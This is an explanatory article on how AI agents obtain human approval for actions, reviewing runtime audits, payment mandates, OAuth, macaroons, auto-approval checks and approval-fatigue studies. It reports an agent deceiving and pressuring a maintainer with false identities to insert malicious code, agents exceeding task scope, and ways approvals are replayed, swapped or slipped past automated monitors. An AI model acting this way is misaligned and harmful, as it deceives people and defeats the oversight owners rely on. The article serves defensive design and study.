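| CrewAI's check before a tool call | No (low severity) | Yes | Not tested |

OpenAI's toolkit ties each pending call to one set of values and won't resume with different ones. Google's toolkit rejected all five mismatched confirmations the researchers sent it, but didn't protect against someone with write access to its database. In LangGraph, Agno and Pydantic AI, the approval was in effect just a yes. When the run resumed, the software took the details of the action from the run's records, and those details could have changed since the owner read them.

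How much a failure matters depends on who can reach the paused run. The gap may be harmless if the shop owner's agent runs on a server where only one trusted program can resume it. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that a careful team can close several of the gaps this way. They tested each runtime's documented feature, not what every company has built with it.

The three passes for binding mean that an approved action stays fixed, but not that a person must have approved it. These approval features run inside the same program as the agent, so an agent that controlled that program could answer for the owner. The researchers treated this as a consequence of the design and left it out of their counts.

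### Reuse, floods and missing records

Runtimes save a copy of a paused run so that it can continue later, perhaps on another machine. In five runtimes, this allowed an action to run twice on one approval. The record that the approval had been used was stored in the run, so restoring an earlier copy erased it. The approvals had no nonce or expiry of their own that would have exposed the repeat. Restoring the run would not have affected a record kept by the bank. The two features that passed prompt the person again for every call.

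The researchers tested seven features for flooding, and none limited the number of requests. (The seventh, which is not in the table, is AutoGen's general way of asking the user a question.) In five runtimes, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals.

The researchers also concluded, from reading the software's interfaces rather than running an experiment, that no runtime produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes store an approval as an unsigned flag. If the shop owner later denied approving a payment, her accountant would find an entry like "approved: yes", which anyone with access to the database could have written.

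### What a later release fixed

*Loopjacking* (Arun Kumar, 2026) reported that a different action could replace an approved one in Agno versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. In their audit, Kodathala and colleagues repeated their test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 (the next release), and 3.1.3 (the latest they measured). The replacement still worked on all three, so a developer who relied on the published range would have wrongly concluded that 3.0.10 was safe.

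On both 3.0 releases, one approval could make the same call run twice, but on 3.1.3 the call ran only once unless someone restored an earlier copy of the run.

### Signed mandates for payments

Payment companies have particular reason to want a record of approval that they can use as evidence in a dispute. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, that record is a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy. An open mandate fixes some terms, such as the payee, the currency or a budget, and lets the agent settle the rest. Software then compares each proposed payment with the signed terms.

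Kodathala and colleagues tested the protocol's reference implementation, the sample software that shows developers how to apply it. The software rejected every attempt to exceed the signed terms. An amount is a single whole number, so a payment can't contain two conflicting figures. The software matches a payee by an identifier instead of a name.

Kodathala and colleagues found two weaknesses, which they attribute to the sample approval screen or to the companies that adopt the protocol, not to the signed mandate. The sample screen shows a name that the merchant chose, although the mandate binds the identifier, so two merchants could look the same to the shop owner. The specification does ask for a trusted display. The second weakness concerns budgets. If she signs a mandate for up to 500 euros in total, the software can enforce that total only if the company using it keeps a record of earlier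 payments. Without one, two payments of 300 euros would each look acceptable.

### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

AP2 covers purchases, while Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has a design for actions in general, described in Architecture Decision Record 0030. The approval contains a digest of the whole action, and the toolkit checks this digest before running the action. The design "fails closed", meaning the action doesn't run if a check fails or can't finish. A language model may advise on a request, but its advice can't replace a person's answer where the policy requires one.

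Kodathala and colleagues rated this the strongest of the outside designs they tested. Their attempts to replace the approved action or add a recipient failed, and each approval worked only once.

They found that the toolkit writes numbers in Python's format, which can give a hundred as "100.0" where the standard form for JSON has "100". For three of five sample numbers, a program in another language would have computed a different digest. A valid approval might therefore be refused, but the flaw doesn't let a false one through. The toolkit also accepted 50 pending requests. Its documentation doesn't promise protection from floods of requests and leaves that to the software around it.

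### Questions written by a tool server

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools. Each tool runs on a server, and the agent's application connects to that server as a client. Through a feature called elicitation, the server can send a form with a question for the client to display to the user.

MCP's Python SDK passed the audit's binding test because the values of a pending call stay on the server, where the client can't alter them. But the server also writes the approval question, and nothing ensures that it matches what the server does next. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced the same approval request, and both went through after the user accepted. The SDK also forwarded text containing invisible characters.

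The two results are consistent, since the audit tested whether the action could change and the later experiment tested whether the person could tell what the action was. If the printing firm ran the server, the shop owner would rely on the firm to describe its own charge to her. For sensitive matters, the MCP specification already directs developers to use a second mode instead of forms. This mode sends the user to a web address and keeps the exchange away from the client. Kodathala and colleagues' findings apply to the form mode and to the applications that display it.

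### Approval through the bank's own channel

Banks and login providers have a method that avoids the agent's software altogether. OAuth is the standard by which a service gives an application limited access to someone's account without revealing her password. The service issues a token, a piece of data that the application presents with each request. An extension from the OpenID Foundation, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), lets the application ask for a token while the person answers on another device. For the invoice, it would work like this:

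1. The agent's software asks the bank's authorisation server for permission and identifies the shop owner.
2. The server contacts her phone directly.
3. She approves or refuses on the phone.
4. If she approves, the server issues a token to the agent's software.
5. The software presents the token to the bank's payment system.

CIBA on its own doesn't require the request to describe one exact payment. It has a field for a short message that appears on both devices, so that the owner can match them, but the application supplies that message. A second standard, Rich Authorization Requests, fills the gap. It replaces broad labels such as "make payments" with structured details, which in simplified form might be:

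```
{"type":"payment","amount":"100.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"printing firm"}
```

The server can use these fields to write the question shown on her phone and attach the same fields to the token. Kodathala and colleagues list the combination among earlier designs that offered approval on a separate channel and tied that approval to an action's details.

An approval token is limited to one payment only if the payment system checks the payment details in it and rejects a token that has already been used. OAuth tokens can often be reused until they expire, which is suitable for reading a calendar but not for paying an invoice.

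### Adopted standards and individual drafts

The documents relevant to approvals differ greatly in official status, which their titles don't always make clear. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, lets anyone post a draft.

| Document | Standing | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Web Authentication, the basis of passkeys | Adopted web standard | A signature from the owner's device |
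| CIBA | Finished OpenID specification | An answer on a separate device |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published by the IETF | Exact details in the request |
| OAuth step-up authentication | Published by the IETF | A demand for a fresh login before a sensitive operation |
| Transaction tokens | Draft of an IETF working group | Context passed between programs in one organisation |
| Authorization receipts | Individual draft | A signed record of one approval |

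The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, developed the technology in the first row to let people log in. The first version of the standard, in 2019, included an optional extension that could have supported approvals by showing the user a text to confirm on the device that signs. The 2021 version dropped the extension, so passkey designs such as Kodathala and colleagues' have to display the action by other means.

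*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), the draft in the last row, argues that Rich Authorization Requests authorise what an application asks for but leave no signature by a named person over the action that ran. It also argues that step-up authentication can demand a fresh login but produces no lasting evidence of what the person approved, and that transaction tokens identify programs rather than people.

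In Schrock's proposal, each approver signs a digest of the action together with a nonce, an expiry time, the version of the policy that applied and the address of the service that should accept the approval. The address resembles the origin in a passkey's signature, and a service must refuse an approval addressed to a different service. When a policy requires several approvers, they all sign the same identifier, which is new for each attempt, so that nobody can combine one manager's signature from Monday's attempt with another's from Tuesday's. The software that starts an action cannot count as one of its approvers.

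Anyone with the right public keys can check such a receipt years later without contacting the company that made it. Schrock notes that the receipt doesn't show whether the approver understood the request, which living person holds the key, or whether the action ran only once. Two systems that keep separate lists of used approvals could each accept the same receipt, and both lists would look correct. To ensure that an approval is used only once, every system that could carry out the action must check the same list.

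The draft is in its eleventh revision and names the standards track as its goal, but that goal is the author's intention, not the IETF's decision. According to its front page, drafts last six months at most and should be cited only as "work in progress". Schrock's company is named after the protocol, so it has an interest in the gaps the draft identifies.

### The confused deputy

Every design so far has one agent, one approver and one service. A business may have several agents, and one can act on an approval given to another. For example, the shop owner's bookkeeping agent might read invoices but have no access to the bank, while a second agent makes payments. If the second agent pays because the bookkeeping agent wrote "the owner has approved this invoice", its only evidence of the approval is that sentence.

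Programmers knew of this kind of failure long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could choose the file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

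Nobody had broken the access rules. The compiler used authority it held for another purpose to carry out the customer's request, and it had no way to keep that authority separate from the customer's. Hardy proposed combining a file's name and the right to use it in a single unforgeable item called a capability. To have output written to a particular file, a customer would have to supply the capability for it. The customer had no capability for the billing file, so the compiler could not have mistakenly used its own authority to write there.

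The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has access to the bank so that it can act for the owner, but it may use that access for anyone who sends it a convincing message. *Agents of Chaos*, as Kodathala and colleagues retell it, describes two related cases. In one, someone posed as the owner in a private channel, and the agent gave that person administrative access. In the other, two agents correctly treated an email as suspicious, but tried to verify it by asking an account that might itself have been compromised.

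A signed approval would remove the need to trust the agent that relays it. If the owner's phone has signed the digest of the 100-euro payment, the signature can safely pass through any number of agents on its way to the bank, because it is valid only for that payment. The bookkeeping agent's sentence lacks this protection because it can accompany any payment.

### Standing permissions

A standing permission makes the deputy's position riskier. If the owner once told the payment agent that it could pay the printing firm without asking, any agent that can instruct the payment agent can also use that permission, even though she may have meant it only for her own requests.

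Runtimes differ in how narrowly they record a standing approval. OpenClaw ties an "allow always" to the command's full list of arguments and the folder it runs in, which is much narrower than permission for every use of a tool. Kodathala and colleagues still rate it only partly protected, because the software checks each new command against a stored description rather than something the owner signed.

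A permission rule also applies only where the software checks it. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization boundaries* separate three controls that developers tend to confuse. Permission rules in the harness determine when an interactive session pauses. The operating system limits which files and resources a program can reach. The application itself has to determine whether a particular outside effect should happen, because the other two controls can't. The slides give the example of a program that enters students' grades through a university's online system. Its requests are not tool calls, so no permission rule applies to them, and the operating system can't distinguish a right grade from a wrong one.

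Scheduled programs widen the gap because they run when nobody is there to answer. UT Austin recommends that the agent prepare an exact list of changes, that a person approve it, and that the application recheck it before releasing anything and keep a receipt afterward. Telling an agent with full access to "fix grades and notify everyone" leaves it to decide which grades to change and whom to notify.

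### Tokens that can only be narrowed

Hardy's capabilities suggest a way to limit what one agent passes to the next. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers described in 2014, let any holder add restrictions but let nobody remove them. The service starts with a secret key $K$ and computes a code from the token's identifier. Each later restriction produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

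$$t_0 = F_K(\text{identifier}), \qquad t_i = F_{t_{i-1}}(\text{restriction}_i).$$

Suppose the bank gives the owner's main agent a token that permits payments from her account and carries the code $t_0$. The main agent adds "only to the printing firm" and computes $t_1$. It passes the restricted token to the bookkeeping agent, which adds "at most 100 euros", computes $t_2$, and passes the result to the payment agent. When the payment agent presents the token, the bank recomputes the final code from $K$ and the listed restrictions and compares it with the token's code. It then checks that the payment satisfies every restriction.

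The payment agent can't delete the limit of 100 euros, because it would need $t_1$, and nobody can work backwards from $t_2$ to get it. If $A_i$ is the set of payments that a token permits after $i$ restrictions, then

$$A_0 \supseteq A_1 \supseteq A_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

so authority can shrink along the chain but never grow.

This limits the damage a hijacked agent at the end of the chain can do, but it doesn't protect against the main agent, which still has the original token. It also doesn't help if the payment agent keeps its own unrestricted access to the bank, since it could be tricked into misusing that access, as Hardy's compiler was. The token records what the agents may do rather than what the owner approved, so three payments of 100 euros would all satisfy it unless the bank also counted them. Macaroons can include a restriction that only a named outside party can satisfy, which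 a designer could use to require a fresh approval from the owner's phone for each payment.

Such a scheme is easiest to arrange when one business runs everything. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by how much common governance the agents share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can intervene anywhere. When an organisation's agents deal with those of its customers and suppliers, there may be failures between them that no single organisation's controls can reach. The shop owner can restrict the tokens her own agents pass, but if the printing firm's agent reports that one of her staff approved a larger order, she can't search the firm's systems to find out where that report came from.

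### When an agent reports an approval

Without a signature to check, the receiving agent has to decide how much weight to give a reported approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat the parties they deal with. It gives particular weight to "principals", the people and companies on whose behalf Claude acts. Everything else that reaches the model, including documents, search results and tool output, counts as input. Claude is meant to treat instructions in such input as information to take into account, not as commands to follow.

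The same roles apply when Claude models work together. A model that directs others, known as subagents, is a principal for them, but what they send back is only input. If a subagent reported that the shop owner had approved a payment, the directing model would have evidence of her wishes, not an instruction from her. There is less protection in the other direction. If the directing model mistakenly told a subagent that she had approved the payment, the mistake could carry more weight because it came from a principal.

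Askell and colleagues also ask for more caution towards messages that would loosen Claude's restrictions than towards messages that would tighten them. Claude can safely follow a request for more care even if the sender claims without proof to be a more trusted party. By the same reasoning, an agent could act on a reported refusal more readily than on a reported approval, because a false refusal delays the printing firm's 100 euros, while a false approval may send the money to somebody else.

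Authority also must not grow as it is passed down, so a company that builds a product on Claude can give its users extra trust, but no more than it has itself. This limit depends on Claude's training, whereas a macaroon enforces a similar limit cryptographically. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always behave as their document describes. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent built on Claude can't tell from the request whether the agent kept to the limit.

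## Do people read what they approve?

An approval bound to the right payment is still weak evidence of a decision if the shop owner taps yes out of habit. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that programmers often approve actions this way, and cited it as a reason to let software make most approval decisions.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A research vendor hired them for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

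Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Anthropic's automated check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The company also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check let through, so their review would have added very little to it.

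Early in a session, testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5 per cent, while the automated check's performance stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared.

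The artificial setting could have pushed the result in either direction. The testers had less reason to be careful because they had no files of their own to lose, but they may have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. The experiment's results include no false-alarm rate, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic measured false alarms separately, on other data. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the product and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. Even so, the gap between 14 and 89 per cent is too large to dismiss. It supports the claim that the check is safer than a person clicking through prompts, but the study didn't include a group whose job was to review each command carefully.

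### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In ordinary use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this doesn't prove they are careless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of them.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which is a more informative figure. They may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. But the rates do suggest that users are willing to refuse when asked about the direction of the work rather than a single command.

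Many users let their agents act without asking first. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing approval for shell commands, and most of these approvals were broad enough to permit almost anything. AWS's guidance, described earlier, warns against standing approvals this broad. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission prompts switched off.

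*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

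### Developers' accounts of their own habits

Two surveys by university researchers had similar findings, although both relied on self-reports. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one answer. Of these, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

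About three quarters of the respondents said they looked more closely when a request would let an agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and almost two thirds said they did so when a request was unexpected. This selective attention works only if the prompt makes a dangerous request look different from a routine one.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely to do this as the others (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Reviewing the finished code doesn't replace reviewing the actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

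Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70 per cent, against 43 per cent of those who had not). The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check less when the agents asked for approval.

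Developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs made them more careful.

### Warnings and bank transactions before agents

These habits are older than AI agents. Salerno and colleagues cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them. They also cite a 2012 study in which Android users paid limited attention to the permissions apps requested and often didn't understand them.

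AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied systems that ask bank customers to confirm each online transaction through a separate channel. They concluded that this protected against some attacks but not against others they considered obvious, and they expected increasingly sophisticated criminals to exploit the remaining weaknesses. The recent European figures on manipulated customers are consistent with that forecast.

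People can do much better than Anthropic's testers. In a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. They had to approve or refuse each of its 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying travel insurance. They blocked 60 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

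Several differences could explain why they did so much better. Yan's requests described each action in plain language, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third deserved a refusal, so refusing was routine, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. In real use, harmful requests are likely to be rare, as in Anthropic's experiment. Even under Yan's easier conditions, 40 per cent of the unwanted actions went through.

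### How an automated approver works

An automated approver is a language model that decides, in place of the user, whether an agent's action may go ahead. Anthropic made its version the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code offer similar features.

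Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes fixed rules that allow low-risk actions, such as reading a file or editing one inside the current project. Most other actions go to a model that decides whether to allow them, based on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to talk it into approving an action. It also doesn't see what the tools return, because planted instructions usually arrive that way.

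The model makes a quick first judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about the actions it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent. When the model blocks an action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

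An automated check doesn't get tired, and it interrupts people less. Anthropic also used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. These data come from real work, unlike the experiment's, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in experience or in the work they were doing. Flagged sessions are also an unusual sample.

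Outside firms tested the check against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, reported successful attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions, and none succeeded with auto mode on. However, only 0.09 per cent succeeded on average with no check, so the models' own resistance explains most of that result. The test's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence for automated checks in general. Attacks on that model succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 6 per cent with Codex's automated reviewer.

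### When nobody has stated the limits

An automated approver has to infer what the user would permit. Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, the user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing that it could overwrite the project's history, or might have approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic calls such signs of consent "approval-shaped evidence", which is a form of laundering.

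Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested this weakness independently in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, using deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The agent proposes deleting another person's files, and the check approves it. Across the three products, the checks approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the actions outside the intended limits. They did not block these actions measurably more often than legitimate ones.

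A more capable model didn't solve the problem. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checks approved only 8 to 26 per cent of those actions and also blocked fewer legitimate ones.

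The results for Claude Code's check depend heavily on the kind of action:

| Test of Claude Code's automated check | Actions wrongly approved |
|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands (1,053) | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| Real actions that went too far (52) | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, limits unstated (24) | 54% |
| The same 24 actions, limits stated | 8% |

The last two rows rest on few cases, and when Yang and colleagues repeated the test with the limits unstated, the figure was 67 per cent instead of 54. They also wrote the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, which makes them more complete than real users' instructions would be. The overall pattern is still plausible, because a model can recognise a destructive command from general knowledge but can't know a limit the user hasn't stated.

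Hiding tool results from the check can also cause wrong approvals. If an agent cancels a computing job by its number, for example, the command doesn't show whose job it is. In the researchers' version of the procedure, models that knew the limits but couldn't see earlier results wrongly approved 60 per cent of out-of-scope cancellations. When they could see those results, they approved 4 per cent. But showing the results to the check would also expose it to any instructions planted in them, so a designer has to weigh that risk against the mistakes caused by hiding them.

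Automated review also changes what an approval means. When a model approves an action, the owner may never have seen it, so the approval doesn't meet Breckenridge and colleagues' definition. The record is evidence only that the model considered the action safe and consistent with the owner's wishes. An attacker has no click to relay or replay, but there is also no evidence of the owner's decision on that action, even if the model is right more often than she would have been.

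### An agent that pressed for approval

An agent can also try to win approval by persuasion, as one did in July 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was evaluating how well agents could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

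In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A student from outside the project had also become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which cites Reuters, reports that he began to doubt his correct conclusion when the agent's accounts argued with him, but then tested the code and stood by his judgement.

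Nobody had falsified the maintainer's screen, forged an answer or reused an old one. The approval step worked because the people involved could inspect the code itself rather than rely on the agent's description of it. They were also considering a single proposal from a stranger, which invites more suspicion than the fiftieth prompt from their own assistant.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It also urges caution in generalising from the incident. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Still, nobody had told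 the agent to deceive anyone. It did so in pursuit of the task, and needing the maintainer's approval was one of the obstacles.

### Fewer questions, or automated review?

One way to address inattentive approval is to ask people less often and make each question easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests make clear what an action will do and whether the user can undo it. They also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since these may only reflect fatigue, and want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single step. The 39 per cent rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with questions about the overall approach. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmations during a task with a single one at the end. Its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, although this doesn't show that they caught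 more mistakes.

Asking people less often isn't enough by itself. In a second group of Yan's participants, a model approved eight harmless actions and asked them only about the other ten, which included all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 54 per cent of the unwanted actions, no better than the 60 per cent in the group that answered every request. A third group wrote rules in advance for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting, and blocked only about 40 per cent. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. All three groups reported feeling in control.

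The evidence for automated review is stronger when the danger is obvious from the command, though much of it comes from a company that sells the feature. The evidence is weak when the limits depend on what the user meant. Clearer instructions help in those cases, before any approval is needed. When Yang and colleagues reran 128 tasks on each product with the limits stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. For the shop owner, one sentence at the start ("pay only invoices for orders I placed") might prevent more mistakes than asking her to approve every payment, if her agent is trying to follow it.

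A hijacked or misaligned agent might ignore the sentence, so a check outside the agent is still necessary. The two responses can work together, with software blocking plainly dangerous actions and a person deciding the few that depend on her intentions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But reviewers may approve changes they should reject, since Yan's second group approved almost half of the unwanted actions even though a model had picked out every one for them.

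## What if the approver hands the decision to a machine?

A user who turns on an automated approver does so openly, but an approver can also let a machine decide without telling anyone. Suppose the shop owner hires a bookkeeper to review every payment her agent proposes. He pastes each request into a chatbot and presses yes or no as it advises. When he presses yes, the bank receives a valid approval of the right payment from the right device, and the owner believes he has checked it himself.

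### A willing approver

The bookkeeper's conduct resembles terrorist fraud, in which the prover helps the attacker without handing over her secret key. Like Alice at the border, the bookkeeper keeps his key but takes part in the deception when he should be answering himself. Every message is genuine, and the party that checks the messages can't detect the help.

The two cases differ in who is deceived. At the border, it is the officer who runs the check. The bank may have no complaint, since it asked for an authorised person's approval and got one. The deception there is of the owner, who pays for a review, or of a regulator that requires one. If the owner consults a chatbot about her own payments, perhaps she deceives nobody.

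The defences don't carry over either. The bookkeeper gives the chatbot only the question, so a protocol that forces helpers to reveal their key wouldn't deter him. Measuring response time wouldn't detect a chatbot that answers as fast as a person reads.

The strong form of I-HITL holds no matter what the owner does with her device, but even it only ensures that a person saw the request and agreed. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that an agent can't physically touch the device. They accept that a determined owner could build a machine to press the button, but she could then hardly claim that the agent had done it without her knowledge. She would be responsible for the approval, even if nobody had thought about it.

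### Raters and survey takers who ask a model

The closest evidence on how often people hand a decision to a machine comes from paid online work. Researchers pay people on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) for answers and judgements. The researchers want a human response, but the workers have a reason to finish with as little effort as possible.

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of MTurk workers had used a language model for a summarising task. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program trained to recognise machine-written text. Xu and Malkin object in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) that summarising is not typical of survey research. They therefore wrote a survey about drones and privacy and gave versions of it to 250 people in the United States in July and August 2025.

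Their survey page recorded typing, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied the survey's text and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open question, and anyone who admitted using a model.

| Platform and version | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
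| MTurk, five minutes | 49 | 84% |
| MTurk, with copying and pasting disabled | 51 | at least 27% |

The gap between the platforms is far too large to be chance, but language models may not explain all of it. About two fifths of the MTurk participants in the five-minute version had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together. Some of those who admitted using a model may have been clicking at random. The differences within Prolific involve four people or fewer and could easily be chance. The last row comes from a looser estimate, because the usual signs depended on pasting. The version with pasting disabled still got many poor answers, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

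Xu and Malkin could not confirm which participants had used a model. Their method could wrongly flag someone who drafts answers in another program, and it would miss someone who retypes a model's answer by hand. It also can't distinguish a participant who had a model fix her grammar from one who let it answer for her. This distinction matters for approvals because an approver who gets help from a model can still make the decision herself, but not if the model answers for her.

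Other researchers report similar difficulties. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed some that came from language models. This figure doesn't measure how often workers used language models, only how many researchers noticed. The share was higher among the most experienced researchers (60 per cent), which suggests that others had missed cases.

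Almost two thirds of those 44 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But in Xu and Malkin's data, the suspected users were slower, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be chance. An employer who looks only for suspiciously quick approvals might therefore miss a bookkeeper who takes time to consult a chatbot. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection in written answers is "not yet feasible". Nine of the researchers who took their survey said they had used generative AI to fill in part of it, which the instructions had not forbidden.

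A browser agent can also take over the whole survey. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin asked three such agents to complete their survey, for a total of 270 runs. Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude finished 17 of 30 runs of the ordinary survey but refused all 30 when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity's agent finished seven of its 30 runs of that no-AI version, and each time it chose the option for respondents who could not guarantee that they would avoid AI.

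An approval page could easily include a similar request. It might stop a well-behaved agent whose owner has told it to "deal with the approvals", but it would not protect against a hijacked one. Xu and Malkin also suggest the locked-down browsers that some universities use for examinations. These are the closest equivalent to the metal box that Bengio and colleagues proposed for smart cards, since they try to cut the person off from outside help. An employer might accept such browsers for a few serious decisions, but probably not for approving every invoice.

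### When the judgement is training data

Developers of language models also pay for human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators rank a model's possible answers, and developers combine the rankings and use them to adjust the model's behavior. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the method is thought to be especially useful for intuitions that people can easily express but can't readily turn into rules.

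If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the chatbot's preference is recorded as a human's. The developer then unknowingly trains the new model to match an existing model's preferences, including its mistakes. A developer who wants a model's rankings can get them more cheaply by querying the model directly, and can label them correctly.

This would be harder to catch than a pasted survey answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that preference data have no correct answers to check an annotator against. A ranking may also be a single click, with no writing style to examine and no pasted text to detect. The surveys above covered written answers, so their percentages can't be applied to rankings, and trained annotators may behave differently from anonymous survey takers.

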